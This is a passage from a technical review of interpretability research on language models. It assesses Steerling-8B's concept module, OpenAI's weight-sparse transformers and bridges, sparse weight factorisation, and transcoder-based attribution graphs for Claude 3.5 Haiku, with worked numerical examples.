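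The 87.6% figure also counts concepts without labels, so people may be able to read less than 87.6% of a prediction. If the known part had contributed 1.1 to "ballot" and the unknown part 3.8, the result would still be 0.89. Guide Labs trains the unknown part to reproduce whatever the correct labels leave out of *h*, so a high figure may only show that this training worked. To find out what unknown concept 5,211 stands for, someone has to study when it is active and guess, which is the kind of post-hoc work the design was meant to replace.

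Ignoring signs can also hide the residual's importance. If the known part contributes +6, the unknown part −5 and the residual +1, concept contribution is 11/12, or about 0.92, even though the residual makes up half of the final score of 2.

Removing the residual would raise concept contribution to exactly 1. Guide Labs tried this on a model with about 1 billion parameters and found that performance dropped enough to justify keeping the residual. Gao and colleagues call this kind of performance loss an alignment tax. To limit the model's dependence on the residual, training randomly drops parts of it, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

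The unknown part could also duplicate the known one. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel around the concepts makes it impossible to change one concept cleanly, because the channel may carry the same idea. If unknown concept 5,211 is partly about elections, turning "state elections" down leaves some of the topic in place. Guide Labs therefore penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. The penalty measures only linear dependence, so it can miss relationships like the one between *x* and *x*².

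Madsen and colleagues reply that linear dependence is the right thing to measure because the parts are added together and the last layer is linear. That is reasonable for dividing a score without counting the same thing twice, but it doesn't establish that the unknown part is free of election-related information, which someone trying to remove the topic needs to know. The linear measure also got worse when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, rising from 1.55 to 2.86 (lower is better).

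### Whether the labels are right

To check the labels, Guide Labs looked up which tokens each known concept favours most, and an AI judge rated how well those tokens matched the label from 1 to 5. The average was 3.77, so turning up a concept tends to favour words that suit its label. This is useful evidence about a concept's effect when it is active, but it doesn't show whether the concept is active in the right text, since a concept that favours election words could still be active in a recipe.

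A separate measure, concept loss, is meant to test whether the right concepts are active. It averages the prediction error over all the labels, and Steerling-8B scores 0.002, where 0 is perfect. But a low score is easy to get, because the labelling network assigned only about 8 of the 33,732 labels to each held-out passage. A program that ignored the text and gave every label a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also score about 0.002. Counting how many of the correct labels appear among the model's most active concepts would be more informative.

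None of Guide Labs' four measures tests for leakage within a labelled concept, and two features of the design make such leakage likely. First, activations are probabilities, as in Mahinpei's experiments. Second, training begins by feeding the last layer the correct labels, as in Koh's independent training, but gradually switches to the model's own estimates. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that learning from those estimates can push extra information into the concepts. They could measure the leakage by replacing the estimates with correct labels in the finished model, holding the other two parts fixed, and seeing how much the model's predictions change.

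*Steerling-8B*, a short forum post about the release, objects that training a model on concept labels may make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Its author asks for expert opinions and offers no test. The objection fails if taken literally, because each active concept contributes directly to the score. But the residual can cancel a mistaken concept's effect on the output, so the labels could describe the model badly even when it performs well.

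Steering is a more direct test. To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the activations in several layers while the model writes. An AI judge then scores the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses the concept and on its quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
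| Naming the concept in the prompt, after main training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering works, although asking the model for the concept did about as well overall and produced better text. After the main training, roughly a third of concepts never became active in the module, no matter how strongly Guide Labs added their directions. The further training therefore rewarded the model for activating an added concept and for using words associated with it. This improved the scores but made them weaker evidence about ordinary use, since the model had been trained to respond to steering.

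To suppress a concept, Guide Labs subtracts its direction and also lowers the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely. When Guide Labs suppressed "academic and commercial publishing" by subtraction alone, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "breakpoints" rose, because their alignment with the concept was negative. The final version leaves the scores of such tokens unchanged. This method works partly as a word filter, so it can keep a topic out of the text without removing it from the computation that produced *h*.

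Fixing the labels before training has the clear advantage that two training runs will share the same list of known concepts. By contrast, sparse autoencoders, which look for features in a finished model, can find different ones each time. Steerling-8B's unknown concepts have no fixed list and could still differ between runs.

### What transparency costs at scale

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that this drawback is minor. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, supervised the research, and Adebayo's *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) promotes models built this way as a new paradigm. The company also offers Steerling-8B through its product Clarity. However, Madsen and colleagues report several failures in detail, and the company has released the model for others to test.

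Their best evidence comes from small models trained with and without the concept module, on the same data and over a thousandfold range of computing power. They trained both ordinary models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models. For each type, they estimated how quickly prediction loss falls as computing power increases, and the limit it would approach with unlimited model size and data.

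| Type of model | Fall in loss with 1,000 times the computing power | Estimated limit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 34% | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Next-token with concepts | 38% | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | 31% | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 39% | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module raises loss by the same small amount at every scale. In the table, loss falls faster with the module than without it, which looks even more favourable, but they attribute this to a distortion among the smallest models. The library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases.

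The estimated limits are too uncertain to settle the matter. Part of the limit comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which a concept module can't change, so a drop from 1.86 to 1.19 is hard to believe. The intervals are also wide, and they overlap for both types of model. The experiments are good evidence that the performance penalty doesn't grow quickly within the tested range, but they don't show how large it would be in a much bigger model.

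Fits to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. Guide Labs' four interpretability measures also improved with computing power, though with a lot of scatter. The overlap between known and unknown concepts was 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted by a fit to computing power alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a fit that treated model size and data separately.

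Guide Labs compared the finished model with open models of similar size, which it says used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The figures are percentages, measured before instruction training.

| Model | Average of seven tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
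| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% lower, close to the "within 10%" that Guide Labs reports. The gap varies widely between models. Steerling-8B scores 23% below OLMo 2. It scores above Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but falls slightly behind both when school maths is excluded. After instruction training, it averages 33.6 on a different set of tests, 26% below the mean of five comparable models.

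These gaps don't show how much the concept module hurts performance, because the models also differ in data, training methods and computing power. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses came from mistakes unrelated to concepts. For example, late in the main training, the program masked so much of the text that MMLU scores fell, though further training restored them. Isolating the module's effect would require training a second 8-billion-parameter model the same way but without the module.

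The leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of every model in the table. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while Steerling-8B solved 8.5% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Steerling-8B was trained with 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵, about 130 times as many. Madsen and colleagues think that an interpretable model at the frontier is feasible, and calculate that the module would make up less than 1% of its parameters. The calculation assumes that the library stays the same size, but they hope to expand it to millions of concepts.

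## Language models trained with few connections, and bridges to ordinary ones

PRISM and Steerling-8B make a language model's last step readable but leave its other layers opaque. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI simplified every layer by training small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A zero weight has no effect, so it is equivalent to a missing connection. Each neuron in these models has only a few dozen connections, while a neuron in an ordinary model connects to thousands of others, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

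The method is meant to discourage superposition. A network that spreads one feature over many neurons needs connections from all of them to each place it uses the feature. When connections are limited, representing the feature with a dedicated neuron works better.

### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers trained to predict the next token of Python code. For each token, the layers share a long list of numbers, usually 2,048 of them. Every layer reads some entries of this list, known as channels, and adds its results to others. Each training step has two parts:

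1. The training program adjusts all the weights as usual, to reduce the prediction error.
2. In every weight matrix, it keeps the weights that are largest in absolute size and sets the rest to zero.

A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its next adjustment puts it among the largest. Training starts with no forced zeros and raises their share gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also limits activations, though much less strictly, keeping one in four.

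One part of the model stays dense, a table with a score for every pair of tokens that reflects how likely the second is to follow the first. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but a reader can look up any of them, and the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Isolating a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, the small sets of parts that a model needs for one task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to end a string of text. They pruned the model separately for each task.

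1. Every node gets an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes a shared channel.
2. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input. This is called mean ablation.
3. A second training run adjusts only the switches, balancing the error on the task against the number of nodes left on.
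4. The result is the smallest circuit found with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well.

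The circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with every other node frozen, and necessary if freezing only the circuit's nodes ruins performance. The necessity test is the more independent check because pruning already selects circuits for sufficiency.

### How one circuit closes a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In these models, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form a single token, `('` or `("`.

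1. A single quotation mark activates one shared channel, and a double one activates another.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One is a detector, which is positive for both marks. The other is a classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head copies the classifier's output to the end of the text. An attention head compares a number from the current token, the query, with a number from each token so far, the key. The better they match, the more it copies of that token's third number, the value. Here the query is constant, the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value.
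4. A positive result raises the score for a double closing mark, and a negative result raises the score for a single one.

The table follows these steps for the text `print('hello`, with invented numbers.

| Token | Detector (key) | Share of attention | Classifier (value) | Amount copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| `('` | 5 | 98.7% | −1 | −0.99 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |

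The total is −0.99, so the model predicts a closing single quotation mark. If the string had opened with a double quotation mark, the total would have been +0.99.

The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of the nodes respond to only one thing throughout the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The other two were harder to separate from the rest of the model. One of them counts how deeply lists are nested, and its six channels have 283 connections.

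That counting circuit is also the best evidence that the method can reveal how a model works. Python encloses lists in square brackets, so a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. If the threshold is 0.15, for example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model closes both lists. Among 20 tokens, they give an average of 0.1, and the model closes only one.

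Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned model. They also made the model close a simple list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too. The explanation reaches the highest level of claim on the scale Shi and colleagues proposed, because it predicted behaviour it wasn't fitted to.

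### When pruning produces the wrong circuit

Most circuits have not been tested this way, and pruning can mislead. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories, confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model, and then checked whether the circuits matched the models they came from.

One task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person named. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules give the right pronoun: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, where the second rule always fails, so it must mostly have used the first. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random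 starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule, which is the same fault as the income rule has in the loan example.

Pruning even found a circuit for a task the model doesn't perform. Drori searched for nodes that would predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun. Freezing a node changes what the remaining nodes receive, so a search over which nodes to freeze can create new behaviour as well as find existing behaviour.

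The necessity test would expose the nonsense circuit, because the full model has no such ability to lose. It might not expose the wrong pronoun rule, since the circuit's nodes could matter to the full model in some other way. Drori also froze nodes at zero instead of at their average, which made the circuits smaller but, Drori suspects, less faithful. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. One reply to the post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the discarded nodes to freeze.

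### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when a single weight matters across all of a model's text, without pruning or choosing a task. Their program set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. It then gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages had in common. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best function checked whether the current token was `import` or `from`.

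To test a function *f*, the program restores the weight only where *f* is true and calculates

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where *f* is true − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

It then repeats the calculation with the weight restored only where *f* is false. A good description has a recovery near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second. Suppose the normal loss is 2.340 and removing the weight raises it to 2.350. If restoring the weight where *f* is true lowers the loss to 2.341, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.349, recovery is 0.1. The weight passes because the first recovery must be at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. The function must also be false for at least half of all tokens, which rules out descriptions that are almost always true.

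The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest because a weight counts only if its average score over ten new samples of text passes reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
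| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns.) The sparse models have a clear advantage, which grows in relative terms as the test gets stricter. The four models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the functions, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that zero weights need no explanation, so the great majority of a sparse model's parameters are understandable. But only the nonzero weights contribute to the model's computation, and about 85% of them in OpenAI's model failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the functions used to describe them were too simple. Nearly all of these functions depended on only two or three neighbouring tokens, so they couldn't describe a weight that matters only inside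 an unfinished string.

A function that passes also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The functions linked different weights to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. This is more detailed than the label "detects digits", but it doesn't explain what the model uses the neuron for. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has published similar AI-written labels for this model's neurons and channels.

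### The cost of sparsity

If a model's size stays the same, setting more of its weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues got both smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. The wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more ways to arrange them.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips have special units for multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which are of little use when the nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, these units are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip.

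Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that models trained this way are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still lists the size limit and the amount of computation required as unsolved problems.

The team trained sparse models mainly to get clean circuits, not to build a better product. In the forum note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls having to train a new model a downside that they accept in return. Gao and colleagues would like to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and look for the same circuit patterns in larger dense models. This would help only if sparse and dense models solve problems in similar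 ways. Their shared mistake on long lists suggests that they sometimes do.

Limiting activations instead of weights may require fewer resources. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced the model's prediction almost fully, and the median was 12. They estimate that a moderately wider model can make up for the loss in performance.

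### Bridges to a dense model

Studying a sparse model shows only how that model works, and the models people use are dense. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model as a surrogate for an already trained dense model with the same number of layers. The surrogate has to match the dense model's activations at every stage as well as its outputs, whereas most surrogates in the earlier cases match only outputs.

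The links between the two models are called bridges. There is one before each attention block and one before each block of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. The dense model stays fixed while the sparse model and the bridges learn together. Besides the usual next-token error, training minimises three others:

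1. **Translation error.** The encoder's output should match the sparse model's actual activations, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's.
2. **Crossing from dense to sparse.** The program runs the dense model up to some point, translates its activations and finishes in the sparse model. The final prediction should match the dense model's.
3. **Crossing from sparse to dense.** The program starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Again, the prediction should match the dense model's.

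The crossings matter because two sets of activations can be similar on average but differ in a detail that later layers depend on. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model computes each block. Training on all 256 combinations would be ideal, but Gao and colleagues used only those that cross from one model to the other once.

Bridges can also carry an edit from the sparse model into the dense one. Suppose a channel in the sparse model is +2 after a double quotation mark and −2 after a single one. Changing "double" to "single" means adding −4 to the channel. If the decoder links the channel to three of the dense model's activations with weights of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.3, the same edit adds −2.0, +0.4 and −1.2 to them. The experimenter can also scale the edit from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full edit).

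Gao and colleagues tested this on one dense model with four layers, using two tasks and a different sparse surrogate for each.

- **Quotation marks.** They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark and edited the channel that records the type of mark. The probability of a single closing mark rose steeply.
- **Colons.** In Python, a line that begins with `while` ends in a colon, but `return True` does not. They edited a channel that distinguishes such lines, to make `return True` look like `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

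These interventions on the dense model had effects in the direction expected from the sparse model. They show that the translated directions carry information about quotation marks and line types, and that the dense model uses it. But the dense model may compute that information through different steps from those in the sparse circuit, because the edit bypasses the computation. Gao and colleagues chose the channels by hand and call the results preliminary. Drori's models also had bridges, but none of Drori's results used them.

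Another problem is that the surrogate, itself a sparse model, would need far more computing power than the dense model it explains. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals. This surrogate could still be wrong about cases outside the set, as Friedman's simplified transformers were on new kinds of brackets.

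### Factorising the dense model's own weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second network. They start with a weight matrix W from a finished dense model and look for two sparse matrices whose product is close to it:

W ≈ AB

Multiplying by A and then by B creates a row of intermediate units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. For example, one unit might subtract the second input from the first and add three times the result to the fifth output. If those inputs are 4 and 1, the unit's activation is 3 and it adds 9 to that output. The units' contributions add up, so an experimenter can freeze one unit without changing the others in the same matrix.

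To find A and B, a program fixes the total number of nonzero entries and alternately improves each matrix while holding the other constant. It minimises the error in the matrix's outputs on a small sample of the model's real activations, so it doesn't use its limited entries on inputs that rarely occur.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Their method came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while other methods, including small networks trained to replace part of a finished model, needed about a million. On four tasks, the circuits from their method also needed fewer edges to preserve or disrupt the model's performance. Exact factorisations with dense matrices needed more edges, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix in two. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in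 one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters.

Replacing one matrix leaves the rest of the model as opaque as before, so they also replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small. The small errors added up, so they had to fine-tune the nonzero entries. For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch with Gao's method.

| Model | Nonzero weights | Training text (tokens) | Prediction loss |
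|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised GPT-2 | 26.8 million | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Factorised GPT-2, fine-tuned | 26.8 million | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 26.8 million | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

The fine-tuned version matched the sparse model after training on less than 1% as much text, not counting the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. But about a third of the sparse model's weights were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao's sparsest models, so the comparison doesn't show that factorising would produce circuits as simple as the one for quotation marks.

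Fine-tuning also weakens the factorised model's link to GPT-2, because it trains the model to predict real text rather than to reproduce GPT-2's predictions. A lower loss therefore doesn't mean that the two models agree more. Yan and colleagues measured each circuit against the factorised model it came from, so those scores don't measure differences from GPT-2 either.

The units may not be meaningful. Yan and colleagues examined six that ranked highly in a task about comparing numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two responded to grammar or names. A matrix can also have many approximate factorisations, and different samples of text or starting points can produce different units. Yan and colleagues therefore present their circuits as explanations of a particular task under a particular procedure, not as the only correct account of the model.

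## Replacement models and text readers built on a language model's activations

Yan and colleagues split a dense model's weights into simpler parts. In much of the research on already trained language models, researchers start from activations instead and train a second network to rewrite them as a short list of features that people can name. If superposition has mixed many features into each neuron, the second network is meant to separate them.

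### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce a list of activations from one point in a language model. Its encoder converts the list into a much longer list of scores, one for each of thousands or millions of features, and nearly all the scores are zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero score by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training minimises the difference between the rebuilt list and the original, plus a penalty for using many features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

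The same activations can have more than one description. Suppose the model has a direction for dogs, (1, 0), and one for legal language, (0.6, 0.8). A text about dog licences might produce two units of the first and one of the second, which add up to (2.6, 0.8). But an autoencoder could learn a single "dog law" feature that points toward (2.6, 0.8). This feature rebuilds the activations equally well using one feature instead of two, so the penalty favours it, even if the model stores the two ideas separately.

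The rebuilt activations are also imperfect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when its later layers receive activations rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao of OpenAI largely agreed with this measure, but proposed also judging autoencoders by how well people can explain when each feature is active.

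An autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point, but not how the model computes the next ones. A transcoder approximates that step by predicting a block of neurons' output from its input, using a larger set of features of which only a few are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders performed at least on par with autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper measures faithfulness by how much the model's prediction loss changes when the transcoder replaces the block, which tests fidelity rather than faithfulness.

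### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to build a readable substitute for much of a language model. They studied a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. The method has seven steps.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active.
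2. Replace every block of neurons with the transcoder's estimate of its output, and leave the attention heads in place. This is the replacement model.
3. Correct it for one prompt. The researchers add error terms, which are the differences between the transcoder's estimates and the original outputs. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.
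4. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. An edge is the activation of one node times the weight that connects it to another. Because of the freezing, the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Prune the graph. A program removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the behaviour explained by about 20%.
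6. Group features with similar roles and label the groups by hand.
7. Change a group's activations in the original model, and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Training is the most compute-intensive step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100 chip. According to Neuronpedia, several outside groups have since rebuilt the method for smaller open models, using either cross-layer transcoders or a simpler design with a separate transcoder for each layer.

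### How Claude finds the capital of Texas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". Haiku could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and the attribution graph contains both routes. In the longer one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group then both activate features that promote "Austin".

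This table shows how the edges into such a feature add up, with invented numbers.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 60% |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.2 | 5% |
| **Total input** | | | **4.0** | **100%** |

The direct edge from "Dallas" is small, at 5%. But if "Dallas" supplies 70% of the input to "Texas", it has another 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% influence through "Texas", for a total of 47%. The pruning program adds up such products over every path to the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that, on 20 prompts, this total predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the direct edges did.

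Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on Haiku itself. They inhibited a group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. They took the features for California from a second prompt, which named Oakland instead of Dallas.

| Change | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
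| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" barely changes | – |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | – | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | – | Sacramento |

The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers hold the neurons' outputs at computed values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect on a feature within that range has to match the graph. Only the knock-on effects beyond that range could differ from it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the changes in the answer, which the method can't guarantee. "Sacramento" is the most convincing, because memorising "Dallas, Austin" alone wouldn't lead a model to produce it. The test shows that Haiku can use a representation of the state to choose a capital, but not how much of the original answer came through that route.

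In another case study, Haiku added 36 and 59. Its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, and they combine near the end. The last-digit path needs an intermediate step because a feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. A feature's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both sums in the first pair must be active for at least one in the second, so it can't represent "the sum is 5". Haiku instead has features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which promote answers ending in 5.

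When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. So the two paths seem real, although the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when one is disturbed.

### What the graphs leave out

Without error terms, the substitute is much less accurate. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls this version the full replacement model, to distinguish it from the local one, which is corrected for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that the full version of their small model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. On the other half, a researcher who relied on it would be explaining a different answer from the original's. They tested only prompts that the original got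 right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher.

Adding the error terms brings agreement to 100%, but only in the way that the residuals in PRISM and Steerling-8B make their sums exact. Nobody can read an error term, and it has no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to one ends there. The average normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. In one example graph from the small model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began in error terms. When Haiku refused an obfuscated request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal, which a safety researcher would particularly want to know.

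Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph also can't show why an attention head attended to a particular word, although it can include the information the head moved. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how Haiku determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many cases like this.

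Feature labels can also be wrong. The researchers first judged one feature from example texts alone and thought it meant "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 usually followed. They then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that the feature was active when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check a label such as "harmful request" this way because they can't list every relevant input.

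Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as successes chosen from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### The same outputs by a different route

A transcoder could match every layer's output and still misrepresent the computation. Suppose a model's first layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and its second turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful transcoder would have a feature for each step. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use a single first-layer feature that activates on "Dallas" and writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's.

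Ameisen's training method can favour the second arrangement. For each feature, the sparsity penalty is

λ · tanh(*c* · *w* · *a*)

where *a* is the feature's activation, *w* is the combined length of everything it writes, and λ and *c* are constants. Suppose that *a* and *c* are 1, and that each word takes a write of length 1. The two separate features cost 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, in units of λ. The merged feature has a combined length of √2 and costs tanh(1.41) = 0.89. Both arrangements reproduce the outputs perfectly, so training prefers the merged one, and its graph leads straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". Erasing "Texas" between the two layers would expose the difference, because the original model would lose "Austin" and the transcoder's version would keep it.

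Experiments on small logical networks with known circuits confirm that cross-layer transcoders can represent a chain of steps as several one-step shortcuts, and that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. The graph for Haiku included the "Texas" step, and the swap to Sacramento supports it. But the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a memorised shortcut, could come partly from the transcoder merging steps in this way.

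Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in their small model. They gave it the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and compared two graphs. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path through seven Copenhagen features, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other. The cross-layer transcoder reduced all the Copenhagen features to ones in the first layer. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to read, but if the original model does build up the answer in stages, the graph leaves them out.

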